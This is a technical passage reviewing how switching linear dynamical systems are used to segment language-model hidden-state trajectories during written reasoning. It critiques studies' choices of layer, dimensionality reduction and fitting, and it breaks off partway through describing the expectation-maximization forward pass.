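# Switching linear dynamical systems for segmenting language-model hidden-state trajectories

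## What a switching linear model of hidden states assumes

A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) is a statistical model that treats each step of a changing process as the result of one of a few simple linear rules, with a hidden label for the rule in force. Engineers and economists have used models of this family since 1970 to follow systems whose behaviour changes from time to time. Since 2025 a few researchers have fitted them to the internal activity of language models during written reasoning, hoping that the resulting segments match stages of the reasoning or show where it starts to fail.

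### Hidden states and trajectories

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of each correction comes from attention, which collects information from the vectors at earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

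The hidden state h_t is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, and usually contains a few thousand numbers. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. If a researcher records the hidden state at the end of each sentence of this reasoning, the trajectory is the resulting sequence of vectors, so a twelve-sentence solution gives a trajectory of twelve vectors.

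Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, took their vectors from the final layer. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, selected one layer for each model. Both then compressed every vector to a state x_t with far fewer dimensions. The practical reason is to reduce the number of coefficients. A linear rule on 2,048 numbers has more than four million coefficients, while a rule on the 40 dimensions that Carson and Reisizadeh kept has 1,600, plus 40 offsets.

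### One linear rule, then several

The simplest model of a trajectory applies the same rule at every step:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + b + ε_t

The matrix A mixes and rescales the coordinates of the current state, b is a constant vector added at each step, and ε_t is Gaussian noise with mean zero. If A shrinks distances, applying the rule repeatedly moves the state toward a single fixed point, (I − A)⁻¹b, wherever it started. A stable linear rule can therefore describe little more than a drift toward one point with some scatter around it. It would fit badly if the hidden states settled in one region while the language model set up a problem and then moved to another while it calculated.

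The switching model therefore adds a regime s_t, a label from 1 to K that follows a Markov chain, so the chance of each next regime depends only on the present one. A K × K table of transition probabilities describes the chain, and its diagonal holds the persistence of each regime, which is the probability of staying in it for another step. A regime with a persistence of 0.9 lasts ten steps on average. The chance of leaving it is 10% at every step, whether it has lasted for two sentences or thirty. This is a substantive assumption about reasoning, because one would expect a model that has been checking its answer for a long time to be closer to stopping.

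Finally, each regime k gets its own matrix, push and noise covariance:

x_{t+1} = A_k x_t + b_k + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, Q_k), whenever s_{t+1} = k

In a one-dimensional example without noise, rule A is x' = 0.9x, with its fixed point at 0, and rule B is x' = 0.5x + 2, with its fixed point at 4. The state starts at 0 and follows B for three steps, then A for two.

| Step | Rule | Calculation | New state |
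|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.5 × 0 + 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 × 2 + 2 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 × 3 + 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | A | 0.9 × 3.5 | 3.15 |
| 5 | A | 0.9 × 3.15 | 2.835 |

At each step, the state moves halfway to 4 under B and a tenth of the way to 0 under A. The state changes direction at the switch but doesn't jump, so someone who had only the six numbers would have to infer the switch from the change of direction.

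The best single linear rule for this record, roughly x' = 0.34x + 2.11, accounts for 73% of the variance in the next state over the same five steps. But its fixed point is near 3.2, where neither of the two rules would settle, so it gives the wrong long-run forecast in both regimes. A single linear rule can therefore fit fairly well even when the system is switching between rules.

Noise makes the inference harder. The two rules agree at x = 5, so a step from there gives no information about which one applied. Even at 3.5, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the first step under A is only about twice as probable under A as under B. Any estimate of the regime is therefore a probability, and the fitting procedure has to combine evidence from neighbouring steps.

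The equation above attaches the regime to the state at which a step arrives, as do Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*. Carson and Reisizadeh attach it to the state from which the step departs in their main text and to the arrival state in their appendix, and Harrasse and colleagues have the same mismatch. The shift does not affect the mathematics, but it moves every segment boundary by one sentence when the labels are aligned with the text. Carson and Reisizadeh also write their rule as a change to the full hidden state, h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_k x_t + b_k) + ε, where the columns of V span the 40 retained directions. After projection, this is the same model with A_k = I + M_k. In all other directions, their equation changes the hidden state only by noise.

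### Whether the continuous state is hidden

In the SLDS proper, nobody sees x_t. A second equation links it to the data:

y_t = C x_t + c + w_t

Here y_t is the measurement, C and c are fixed, and w_t is measurement noise. Both the regime and the continuous state are then hidden, and the analyst has to infer them together.

Neither Carson and Reisizadeh nor Harrasse and colleagues include such an equation in their fitted models. They compute x_t directly from the recorded hidden state and treat it as known, so the regime is the only latent variable. This simpler model is a switching autoregression, which Linderman and colleagues call an autoregressive hidden Markov model and list as a special case of the SLDS. Carson and Reisizadeh call it an "SLDS", and Harrasse and colleagues call it a "switching dynamical system".

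Part of the difference is computational. When x_t is known, the analyst can calculate the regime probabilities exactly with little computation. When it is hidden, every possible history of regimes implies a different estimate of x_t. Four regimes over ten steps already allow more than a million histories, so the analyst has to approximate.

The difference also affects what the fitted rules mean. A computer reads out a hidden state with almost no measurement error, so treating x_t as known is defensible. But a sentence's wording may change the hidden state in ways that don't affect what comes next. The SLDS proper can assign this variation to w_t and keep it out of the dynamics. A switching autoregression must treat it as part of the state, which distorts the estimated rule. Suppose an underlying quantity follows a slope of 0.9, and wording adds independent variation with the same variance.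 Regressing each recorded value on the previous one would then give a slope of 0.45, so a slowly decaying process would appear to decay quickly. Carson and Reisizadeh tested versions of their model without the switching, without the projection, and without the dependence on the present state, but none of these comparisons tests whether variation from wording distorts the fitted rules.

### Origins of the model

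Researchers studied switching systems before they allowed the linear rule itself to switch. In *On state estimation in switching environments*, Ackerson and Fu (1970) studied linear systems whose noise came from one of several Gaussian distributions that differed in mean or variance, with a Markov chain selecting among them.

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, let the parameters of an autoregression change with a hidden Markov chain. He applied the method to postwar American national output and found recurrent shifts between positive and negative growth, which he proposed as an objective criterion for dating recessions. The language-model studies similarly aim to define episodes by their fitted labels, but Hamilton started from a series in which growth and decline already had an agreed meaning.

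Ghahramani and Hinton (2000) brought the approach into machine learning in *Variational Learning for Switching State-Space Models*, with a model that combines hidden Markov models and linear dynamical systems. Their procedure alternates between dividing a series into approximately linear regimes and learning the parameters of each regime.

In all the standard versions, regime changes do not depend on the continuous state x_t. Linderman and colleagues describe this as an open loop and note that the model therefore cannot learn to switch whenever the state enters a certain region. Their recurrent SLDS makes the transition probabilities depend on x_t through a logistic regression. They compared the two on an artificial system that traces ovals like a car on a racetrack, with four regimes for the parts of the track. The recurrent version learned to generate regular laps. Samples from the standard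 version did not resemble the original, because the time spent in each regime did not depend on the car's position.

This limitation probably matters for reasoning too. A calculation ends when the result is reached, and the hidden state x_t may well reflect that, but in the models of both Carson and Reisizadeh and Harrasse and colleagues, the chance of a switch does not depend on x_t. Harrasse and colleagues tested the Markov assumption on their inferred regime sequences by comparing the observed two-step transitions with those implied by the one-step table, and by checking whether a chain with a longer memory would fit better. For the reasoning-trained models, the simple chain usually did better. These tests examine whether switches depend on earlier regimes, but not whether they depend on x_t.

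### Why a hidden state does not determine the next one

A dynamical system is closed if its next state depends only on its present state and random noise. The sequence of a transformer's hidden states at one layer is not closed, for two reasons.

The noise term has to account for sampling. Between h_t and h_{t+1} the language model writes a whole sentence, drawing each token from a probability distribution. From the same context, one run may continue with a check of the previous line and another with the final answer, and the two next hidden states may be far apart. Gaussian noise spreads the next states in a single cluster around the predicted point, so it cannot produce the two clusters that result from a choice between two kinds of sentence. A switching model can fit them by giving each cluster its own regime, but the regime label then records little more than which kind of sentence was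 sampled.

The other reason is that attention lets the model compute the vector at a new token from the stored results of lower layers at every earlier token, including those in the question. Two traces with nearly equal h_t but different contexts can therefore continue quite differently. In a standard transformer, the layer-16 vector at the end of one sentence is also never a direct input to the layer-16 vector at the end of the next. It can affect the later vector only by influencing the tokens the model writes in between. Much of the predictability from x_t to x_{t+1} probably comes from their shared problem, earlier text and style. The matrix A_k is best read as a table of regression coefficients, not as a mechanism inside the network.

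These assumptions suit recurrent neural networks better. A recurrent network computes its next state from its present state and the current input, so *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) adds an input term to the SLDS, which then depends on the same quantities as the network. The equations of Carson and Reisizadeh and of Harrasse and colleagues have no such term for the sampled text. Adding one would be awkward, because the relevant input is the whole context and the sentence that leads to h_{t+1} is itself part of what one would like to predict.

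Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts at fixed points in a dialogue and modelled the resulting shift toward false claims. Their simulation reproduced the rapid shifts only when they added displacements to the state by hand, with sizes estimated from the dialogues containing misleading prompts. The displacements were necessary because the cause of the shifts lay outside the state.

Carson and Reisizadeh state one more condition for the reduction to d dimensions. A small nudge to the hidden state in a discarded direction should hardly change its expected next movement. They present the whole construction as a "tractable approximation", and Harrasse and colleagues likewise deny that activations come from an exactly specified switching system. This caution is appropriate because a descriptive model may predict well and simulate convincingly without its regimes corresponding to anything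 in the transformer.

### When a regime is more than a partition

Because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, a few linear rules can approximate a nonlinear process that has no discrete states. *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (2018) describes the SLDS in these terms. For example, Linderman and colleagues fitted their recurrent version to simulated data from the Lorenz system, a set of three smooth equations known for chaotic motion, and it approximated the dynamics well. The Lorenz equations contain no switch, so the fitted regimes are only a useful way to divide up the space.

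Harrasse and colleagues require a regime in a language model to persist over time, govern how the internal representation evolves, and be identifiable from the recorded trajectories. These requirements are sensible, but a partition of the space can largely meet them. A smooth process that moves slowly stays in each part of the space for many steps, so its labels persist. Harrasse and colleagues also found that prediction gets worse when they shuffle the labels and keep the fitted rules fixed. The same would happen in the Lorenz case, because a local straight-line approximation fails when applied in the wrong place. Their proof that the regimes are identifiable, up to renaming, assumes that a switching process with a known number of distinct regimes produced the data, so it cannot be evidence that one did.

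Overlap between the regimes would be a more telling sign. In the worked example, a state of 3 moves up to 3.5 under rule B and down to 2.7 under rule A. The position alone is not enough to predict the direction, so the label adds information. If the regimes occupied separate regions, the position would determine the label, and the label would add no information.

Even overlap would not rule out a continuous explanation, because the missing information could be a gradually varying quantity in the discarded dimensions. The discrete reading would be better supported if the observed behaviour also clustered around a few rules, with little in between. Carson and Reisizadeh argue along these lines from the errors of their single linear rule, whose distribution had several humps. They compare this to a particle that rests in one of several wells and occasionally hops to another. But a sample that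 mixes different kinds of sentence could also produce humps, so the argument is at most suggestive.

Calling a regime a reasoning phase is a further claim. Suppose a trace alternates between formulas and prose, and the hidden states follow a different rule in each. The two regimes would be real, but we could only tell whether the language model was planning, calculating or checking by comparing the regimes with the text.

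### Four studies with opposed conclusions

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted four regimes to sentence-level hidden states from eight models and concluded that the regimes represent distinct phases of reasoning, possibly including failure. Harrasse and colleagues compared base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning-trained counterparts and concluded that reasoning training reorganises the regimes so that they are more differentiated and align with stages of reasoning.

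Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, came to the opposite conclusion, that reasoning is a continuous process. In 997 traces on mathematics problems, their fitted regimes had almost no agreement with the phases (NMI of at most 0.005). Abbas (2026), in *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, used an SLDS with a hidden continuous state and three modes, called Normal, Insight and Backtrack, but applied it to the step-by-step scores of a separate grading model instead of hidden states. Abbas concluded that the SLDS gives well-calibrated warnings of wrong answers.

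The choice of network does not easily explain why Harrasse and colleagues disagree with Gupta and Kumar. Both groups studied the version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason, and both used problems from the MATH benchmark.

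## Turning generated text into a low-dimensional trajectory

A switching model can only find differences that are still present in x_t. To construct x_t from the generated text, the analyst decides what counts as a step, which token represents it, which layer to read, which steps to drop, and how to reduce each hidden state from several thousand numbers to a few dozen. Carson and Reisizadeh made nearly all of these choices differently from Harrasse and colleagues.

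| | Carson and Reisizadeh | Harrasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8, with 2 to 70 billion parameters | 4 pairs, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Step | Sentence | Sentence |
| Token | State "immediately following" a sentence boundary | Last token of the sentence |
| Layer | Final | A middle layer, the final layer, or an average of both |
| Steps dropped | Movements of 10 units or less | None mentioned |
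| Reduction | PCA, d = 40 | CEBRA, d not stated |

### The two corpora

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 trajectories from eight models, none of them reasoning-trained, using questions from eight datasets (their abstract counts seven) that range from school arithmetic to everyday physical common sense. The trajectories contain about 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next, or roughly four each, so a typical trajectory has only five recorded states. This is very short for a model with four regimes. At a persistence of 0.9, the average regime would last about twice as long as a typical trajectory, so the data contain little information about long-lived regimes.

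Their separate dataset on misleading prompts is larger in this respect, with about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 steps each, from two models and twelve themes of misinformation.

Harrasse and colleagues used 7,473 problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), 500 from MATH, 800 from SVAMP (short word problems) and 4,000 from MMLU-Pro (harder questions from many subjects). In three of their four pairs, the reasoning-trained model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They fitted each model on each dataset separately, which avoids most of the pooling problems discussed below.

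### Sentences, tokens and what represents a step

Carson and Reisizadeh support their choice of sentences over tokens by measuring how far the hidden state moves in one step, ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖. They report that most movements between tokens are small and that those between sentences are "orders of magnitude larger", which they interpret as a sign of semantic change.

The distances do not show this. The movement over a sentence is the vector sum of the movements over its tokens. For a sentence of 25 tokens, it can be at most 25 times the average token movement, and would be about five times the average if the token movements pointed in unrelated directions. An average difference of a hundredfold would require sentences of at least a hundred tokens, or different units for the two measurements. The final-layer state should also move a good deal from one token to the next, because it is used to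 predict a different word each time.

A better reason, from Harrasse and colleagues, is that a single token has too little context to show what kind of reasoning is under way. But using sentences also has drawbacks. A model may identify an error and correct it within one sentence, and the trajectory then has a single point for both. The fitted rule also treats a three-word sentence and a sixty-word sentence as equal steps. Splitting at punctuation is probably unreliable in mathematical text, since decimal points look like full stops and displayed formulas often end without one.

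Harrasse and colleagues represent each sentence by the hidden state of its last token, which has access to all the earlier ones. Averaging over the sentence's tokens instead gave weaker separation between regimes and lower predictive R². The lower R² is a reasonable argument for using the last token, although the two R² values measure prediction of different targets. Better separation is not a good reason to choose it, because the researchers hope to find well-separated regimes, and picking the representation that shows them best favours a positive result.

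The phrase "immediately following" in Carson and Reisizadeh's definition leaves it somewhat unclear which token they recorded. If they recorded the first token of the next sentence, the vector would depend heavily on whether that token was "So", "Wait" or a digit, and the regimes might sort sentences by their opening word.

In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues avoid choosing a single token by using all the token vectors in a step. They compute the table of the vectors' inner products (the Gram matrix) and describe the step by its eigenvalues, which measure how widely the vectors spread and over how many directions. The eigenvalues do not change if all the vectors rotate together, so this description is comparable between models of different width. For the same reason, two steps with quite different content can have the same description. Abbas works from a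 grading model's scores and so does not have to choose a token or a layer.

### Which layer

Harrasse and colleagues argue for using middle layers because early layers have not yet begun to organise the computation, and the coming output dominates the last layers so strongly that the states collapse into a few modes of token prediction. They chose layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 for Qwen2.5-14B and layer 20 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all between 60% and 75% of the way through the network.

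If the argument is right, it counts against Carson and Reisizadeh's use of final-layer states, and also against much of Harrasse and colleagues' own evidence. Their results for each dataset come from the last layers of the three models (31, 47 and 27), and the figures in their main comparison of base and reasoning-trained models are averages of these results. Another of their tables averages over the middle and final layers and shows a broadly similar pattern, so the inconsistency probably does not reverse their conclusion. However, reproducing the main comparison requires using the layers that the paper advises against.

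They also justify choosing the middle layers by noting that persistence and the number of regimes in use are high there. But they later compare the models on these quantities, among others, so the choice could bias the comparison. The contrast between base and reasoning-trained models is visible at most depths in their plots, which makes this less of a concern, but an external criterion for choosing layers would be safer.

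Studies that judge layers by external criteria disagree about the best depth. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), models listed concepts, and a classifier given principal components of the residual stream recognised switches between semantic categories best in the middle layers. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used layer 1 for models playing a multi-round game, because a regression on that layer's activations predicted a known quantity well. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that the amount of change over time separated correct from incorrect traces across a broad range of layers, at least in a reasoning-trained model. The right layer seems to depend on the quantity of interest. Gupta and Kumar used layer 16 of the reasoning-trained Llama 8B, where Harrasse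 and colleagues used layers 22 and 31, so depth may be one source of their disagreement.

### Small movements and pooled models

Carson and Reisizadeh discarded every transition in which the hidden state moved by 10 "normalized units" or less, to remove jitter. They do not report how many transitions this removed, or whether they joined the states on either side of each gap or split the trajectory there.

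Filtering out short movements can create modes. If movements along one direction follow a normal distribution centred on zero, removing those shorter than one standard deviation deletes 68% of them and leaves two humps with a gap between them, even though a single process produced the data. The effect is weaker when the state moves in many directions at once, because a movement can then be short along one direction but long overall. Whether it matters here depends on the share of transitions removed.

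The filter also selects on the outcome, since the size of the movement depends on h_{t+1}, which the model is meant to predict. The expected movement is close to zero near a regime's fixed point, so the filter is more likely to remove steps where the trajectory has settled in a stable regime.

Pooling the eight models could produce several modes even without a filter. Their hidden states range from 2,048 dimensions (Gemma-2B) to 8,192 (Llama-2-70B). If the coordinates of a prediction error were independent, each with a variance of one, its length would be close to the square root of the number of dimensions, about 45 for the narrowest model and 91 for the widest, with a spread of less than one. A pooled histogram of these lengths would show a separate hump for each width. Real errors have correlated coordinates, which would broaden the humps, but models also differ in the overall scale of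 their hidden states, a difference that would remain after the projection to 40 dimensions.

This is an inference, and no one has shown it for these data. It matters because the several humps in the single linear rule's errors are Carson and Reisizadeh's main reason for introducing regimes. Plotting the errors for each model and dataset separately, with and without the filter, would settle the question.

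The difference in width is a more basic problem because vectors of different lengths cannot share one projection matrix V, yet the paper describes a single V and does not explain how the models were combined. A separate matrix for each model would allow for the different lengths, but the tenth coordinate in one model would then have no particular relation to the tenth in another, so one set of linear rules for all the models would make little sense.

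### Principal component analysis and the choice of 40 dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping the first d directions as the columns of V gives the reduced state

x_t = Vᵀ(h_t − h̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Among all linear projections to d dimensions, this one retains the most variance.

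Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 directions, which capture about 50% of the variance. They chose this number for tractability, since further directions would add less and less variance while increasing the computation needed to fit the model. They state that the process is not confined to these 40 dimensions. They also mention a gap in the variances at the 40th direction, which would be a better reason to stop there, but they do not give its size.

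Their appendix gives the relative error of this truncation as 0.50. The formula beside it is the square root of the discarded share of the variance, which is 0.71 for a discarded share of 0.5. The authors appear to have reported the discarded share itself. An error of 0.50 would mean that the 40 directions retained 75% of the variance.

The slip has some bearing on the paper's theory. The reduction assumes that a small change to the state in a discarded direction hardly affects the next movement. The appendix bounds this effect by a sum of two terms. One of them, ρ, is the largest share of the expected movement that lies outside the retained subspace at any state. The paper proposes to make ρ small by choosing d large enough. A maximum cannot be below the corresponding average, so if the recorded movements are used in place of the expected ones, as they are in the appendix, ρ is at least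 0.71, which is far from small.

However, the appendix already contains a bound without ρ, and adding a positive term only makes it looser. The tighter bound does not depend on d, so the theory gives no reason to prefer 40 dimensions to 10 or 100. The only basis for the choice is how much computation it takes.

The paper's main text and appendix also describe different analyses. The main text applies PCA to the hidden states, the appendix applies it to their changes from one sentence to the next, and both report about 50% of the variance. The two analyses usually give different subspaces. For example, a direction that encodes the topic of the question and hardly changes during a trace would rank high in PCA of the states and low in PCA of the changes. Keeping that direction makes the next state easy to predict, because the topic nearly always stays the same from one sentence to the next.

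In the dataset on misleading prompts, 40 dimensions capture about 87% of the variance. The reduction is not necessarily better there, because the data come from two models and twelve themes, with many traces each, and so vary less. Carson and Reisizadeh also standardised every coordinate of these hidden states before PCA and whitened the result, rescaling each retained direction to the same variance. Whitening leaves the family of possible linear rules unchanged but alters R², because the fortieth direction now contributes as much as the first. The share of variance also depends on how much the data are averaged beforehand. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* reports that four components held more than 60% of the variance, after the analysis had averaged over games and reduced the data to 64 rows.

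### What the retained variance consists of

The same work averaged over games because an ordinary PCA would have mixed variation between games, layers and conditions with variation from round to round. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) raises a similar concern that hidden-state signals of correctness are hard to interpret when the data combine very different questions, and it compares successful and unsuccessful traces of the same question at the same relative position. In a corpus of eight datasets, such as Carson and Reisizadeh's, the leading directions may largely reflect which dataset a question came from.

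Even within one task, the directions of greatest variance can reflect something other than what the analyst is looking for. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) applied PCA to COCONUT and CODI, two models that reason through a short chain of internal vectors instead of written sentences. The leading directions corresponded to position in the chain, and in one of the models the average paths of correct and incorrect answers nearly coincided. Gupta and Kumar likewise found that the leading PCA directions are unrelated to those that distinguish phases of reasoning.

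Part of the remedy is to subtract, before PCA, a baseline computed from other traces of the same question. Subtracting a trace's own average instead would let later sentences influence earlier states. In a trace of five states, for example, the next state makes up a fifth of that average.

### CEBRA, an encoder trained on neighbouring steps

Harrasse and colleagues replaced PCA with a version of CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis published in 2023 for analysing brain recordings and behaviour together. CEBRA trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each hidden state into a short vector. Through contrastive training, the encoder learns to place adjacent steps from the same problem (positive pairs) close together, and to separate each step from distant steps in the same problem and from steps in other problems (negatives).

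For a step with encoded vector x, positive partner x⁺ and negatives x⁻, all scaled to length one, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(x·x⁺/τ) / ( exp(x·x⁺/τ) + Σ exp(x·x⁻/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the true neighbour from the whole set when the choice depends on similarity. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. With a similarity of 0.9 to the neighbour and 0.1 to a single negative, the loss is 0.37 at τ = 1 and 0.0003 at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature, this example barely changes the encoder, and training depends mostly on closer negatives.

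Harrasse and colleagues do not state the temperature or d. Omitting d is more serious, because the number of parameters grows with d² and they chose the number of regimes using a penalty for parameters.

This training is attractive for studying dynamics because the encoder can ignore large variations unrelated to the order of the steps. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) shows, with theoretical guarantees, that contrastive learning can recover switching linear dynamics behind a nonlinear measurement, but the guarantees assume that such dynamics produced the data. The loss that Harrasse and colleagues use also contains no regimes. It rewards the encoder for placing the next state near the present one, which amounts to assuming slow movement everywhere.

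The training therefore favours some of the properties that the study later measures. If neighbouring steps lie close together, the next state is easier to predict and regimes tend to last longer. An encoder that mapped all the steps of a problem to a single point, with a different point for each problem, would allow nearly perfect prediction but remove all the dynamics. Negatives from the same problem discourage this, but negatives from other problems encourage the encoder to represent which problem a step comes from. Harrasse and colleagues tested one part of this concern by training on random pairs, and the difference between base and reasoning-trained models remained.

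### The comparison with PCA

Appendix E.4 of their paper compares three pipelines. The first combines CEBRA with the main study's fitting procedure, the second keeps CEBRA but assigns the linear rules with a mixture of experts, and the third fits the switching model to PCA coordinates. The appendix plots predictive gain over a single linear rule, the number of regimes in use, persistence, and two measures of the transition table.

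The PCA pipeline was competitive in predictive gain in some settings. Its main disadvantage was that it used more regimes and left them sooner, which Harrasse and colleagues call over-fragmentation. The mixture of experts had the highest persistence but used few regimes. They concluded that CEBRA with the standard fitting procedure gave the best overall balance.

Without known regimes to compare with, nobody can tell whether the PCA pipeline breaks up real episodes or CEBRA smooths over real changes. CEBRA's encoder draws neighbours together, so one would expect it to produce longer regimes. The comparison of predictive gains is also weaker than it looks, because each pipeline predicts its own coordinates, so a gain of 0.05 in CEBRA coordinates and the same gain in PCA coordinates refer to different targets. The PCA pipeline still showed the difference between base and reasoning-trained models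 qualitatively, which helps the wider argument because this result does not depend wholly on CEBRA.

### The claimed criterion for preferring CEBRA

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a mathematical criterion, which they present as exact. It uses two quantities for each representation. B measures how well the two most similar regimes separate, by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. M is the largest squared difference between the predictions of the true regime's rule and of any other, so it measures the worst cost of picking the wrong rule. The criterion says that CEBRA has a lower prediction error than PCA if and only if

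B_CEBRA − B_PCA > log(M_CEBRA / M_PCA)

The derivation begins with an upper bound on the expected squared error R:

R ≤ noise + (K − 1) · e^(−B) · M

The probability of choosing the wrong regime is at most (K − 1)e^(−B), and the loss from a wrong choice is at most M. If both representations have the same noise and K, the criterion holds exactly when CEBRA has the smaller right-hand side.

A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error. For example, suppose there are two regimes and the noise is 1 in both representations, with B = 1 and M = 1 for PCA, and B = 2 and M = 2 for CEBRA. The criterion favours CEBRA because 1 exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the bounds are 1.37 for PCA and 1.27 for CEBRA. But the actual errors could be 1.05 for PCA and 1.20 for CEBRA, which are within these bounds. The same reasoning applies with the two names exchanged, so the "if and only if" is false in both directions.

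There is also no reason for the noise term to be equal in the two cases, since it is the part of the next state that the rules cannot predict, measured in the units of the representation. Units affect the criterion itself too. Dividing all the CEBRA coordinates by ten leaves B unchanged but reduces M_CEBRA by a factor of 100, which lowers the right-hand side by 4.6. This makes the condition much easier to meet without improving the representation. CEBRA's loss depends only on the directions of its vectors and leaves their length arbitrary, so scale alone could determine the result of a comparison with unscaled PCA coordinates.

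Harrasse and colleagues report that the condition holds in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning-trained models and in 4 of 16 for base models, or half of the 40 cases overall. But they also write in the same appendix that it holds for every combination of model and dataset. The counts are more specific and match their description of the accompanying plot, so the second claim is probably left over from an earlier version.

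Taken at face value, the criterion would recommend PCA for 12 of the 16 base cases, which would be awkward because the study encodes both kinds of model with CEBRA and then compares them. Harrasse and colleagues prove elsewhere that making fewer errors in assigning regimes raises the lower limit on measured persistence, so a representation that suited reasoning-trained models better could make their regimes look longer-lived. The criterion is too weak to establish that this happened. Comparing errors directly on a common target would be more informative.

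### A procedure for choosing d

None of these studies compares a range of values of d under the same conditions. Carson and Reisizadeh tested only 40 dimensions and the full hidden state. The following procedure would address most of the objections above, and it also applies to the choice of layer and encoder.

The analyst should first split the data by question, so that no question has traces in both the training and test sets, and should fit the projection or encoder on the training questions only. Candidate values for the dimension d might be 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. By Harrasse and colleagues' count, a four-regime model has 672 parameters at d = 10, 9,852 at d = 40 and 38,892 at d = 80. If Carson and Reisizadeh's transitions were spread evenly over their models and datasets, each regime would have about 156 transitions for a given model and dataset. At d = 40, the analyst would have to use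 these to estimate 41 coefficients for each of 40 coordinates, and at d = 80 the estimates would be very poor.

Every candidate must then predict the same target. A suitable one is the next hidden state h_{t+1}, standardised so that a few large coordinates do not dominate. An encoder such as CEBRA needs a regression from x back to h to make this prediction, and Harrasse and colleagues already train a linear decoder for their interventions. One-step R² for x_{t+1} is unsuitable because x_{t+1} changes with d. For example, a single direction with 10% of the variance might be predictable with an R² of 0.9, and 40 directions with 50% of the variance with an R² of 0.6. If the other directions are set to their average, the single direction explains 9% of the variance in the full hidden state and the 40 directions explain 30%. BIC has the same defect for comparing values of d, since the likelihoods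 are for data of different dimensions.

Next, the analyst should check whether the segments stay similar when d changes. For each pair of neighbouring values, such as 20 and 40, normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well the two sets of labels agree, even if the fits name the regimes differently. Two fits may agree only because both divide traces into an early and a late part, so the comparison needs a baseline. The analyst can get one by comparing each trace's labels at d = 20 with the labels of another trace of similar length at d = 40. Repeating the fit at the same d with different starting values shows how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone.

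A reduction can predict well and produce stable segments but still miss the phases of reasoning, since the predictable part of a hidden state may be mostly topic and position. To test for this, the analyst uses annotated sentences to train a classifier that identifies the phase from x_t at each d, and another that identifies it from the full h_t. Both classifiers also receive the sentence's position in the trace, so that position alone cannot account for a difference between them. If the phase can be identified from h_t but not from x_t, the reduction has removed it, and a failure to find phases among the regimes would not be evidence about whether the reasoning has discrete phases.

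A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest d at which prediction is about as good as at any larger value, the segments agree with those at the next value up, and the classifier on x_t performs nearly as well as the one on h_t. These criteria may conflict. For example, prediction might stop improving at 20 dimensions, while the classifier might need 200 to identify the phases, which would be too many for the available data. In that case, the analyst could learn a few phase-related directions from one set of annotated traces, add them to the 20, and fit the switching model to a different set of traces.

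## Fitting the model and reading off the segments

Once the reduced states x_t are fixed, the analyst still has to estimate the linear rules and the regime at each step. Either would be easy to find given the other. With the regimes known, the analyst could fit each rule by regression on the moves that belong to it, and with the rules known, could compare their predictions with each observed move to infer which regime probably produced it. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Carson and Reisizadeh fit their models this way, as do Harrasse and colleagues.

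### One round of expectation-maximization

A trace has states x_1 to x_T. Regime s_t governs the move from x_{t−1} to x_t, so the first regime is s_2. The unknowns are A_k, b_k and Q_k for each regime, the probability π_k that a trace starts in regime k, and the transition table Π, where Π_ij is the probability that regime j follows regime i. The density of N(A_k x_{t−1} + b_k, Q_k) at x_t, written f_t(k), measures how well regime k fits the move.

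EM needs starting values, which Carson and Reisizadeh took from K-means for their data on misleading prompts. K-means groups points by position, so it gives a weak start when regimes overlap, because two rules can apply at the same position and differ only in where they send the state next. Clustering the errors of a single linear rule would also use the direction of each move. Carson and Reisizadeh clustered such errors in their main corpus, but they did so to choose the number of regimes and colour their plots. The plotted regimes therefore ignore the order of the points in time and may differ from those of the fitted switching model.

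The forward pass goes through the trace from the beginning:

p_t(k) = Σ_i a_{t−1}(i) Π_ik, with p_2(k) = π_k

a_t(k) = p_t(k) f_t(k) / c_t, where c_t = Σ_j p_t(j) f_t(j)

Here p_t(k) is the probability of regime k at step t given the observations before x_t, and a_t(k) is the probability given the observations up to and including x_t. The log-likelihood of the trace is the sum of log c_t over all t.

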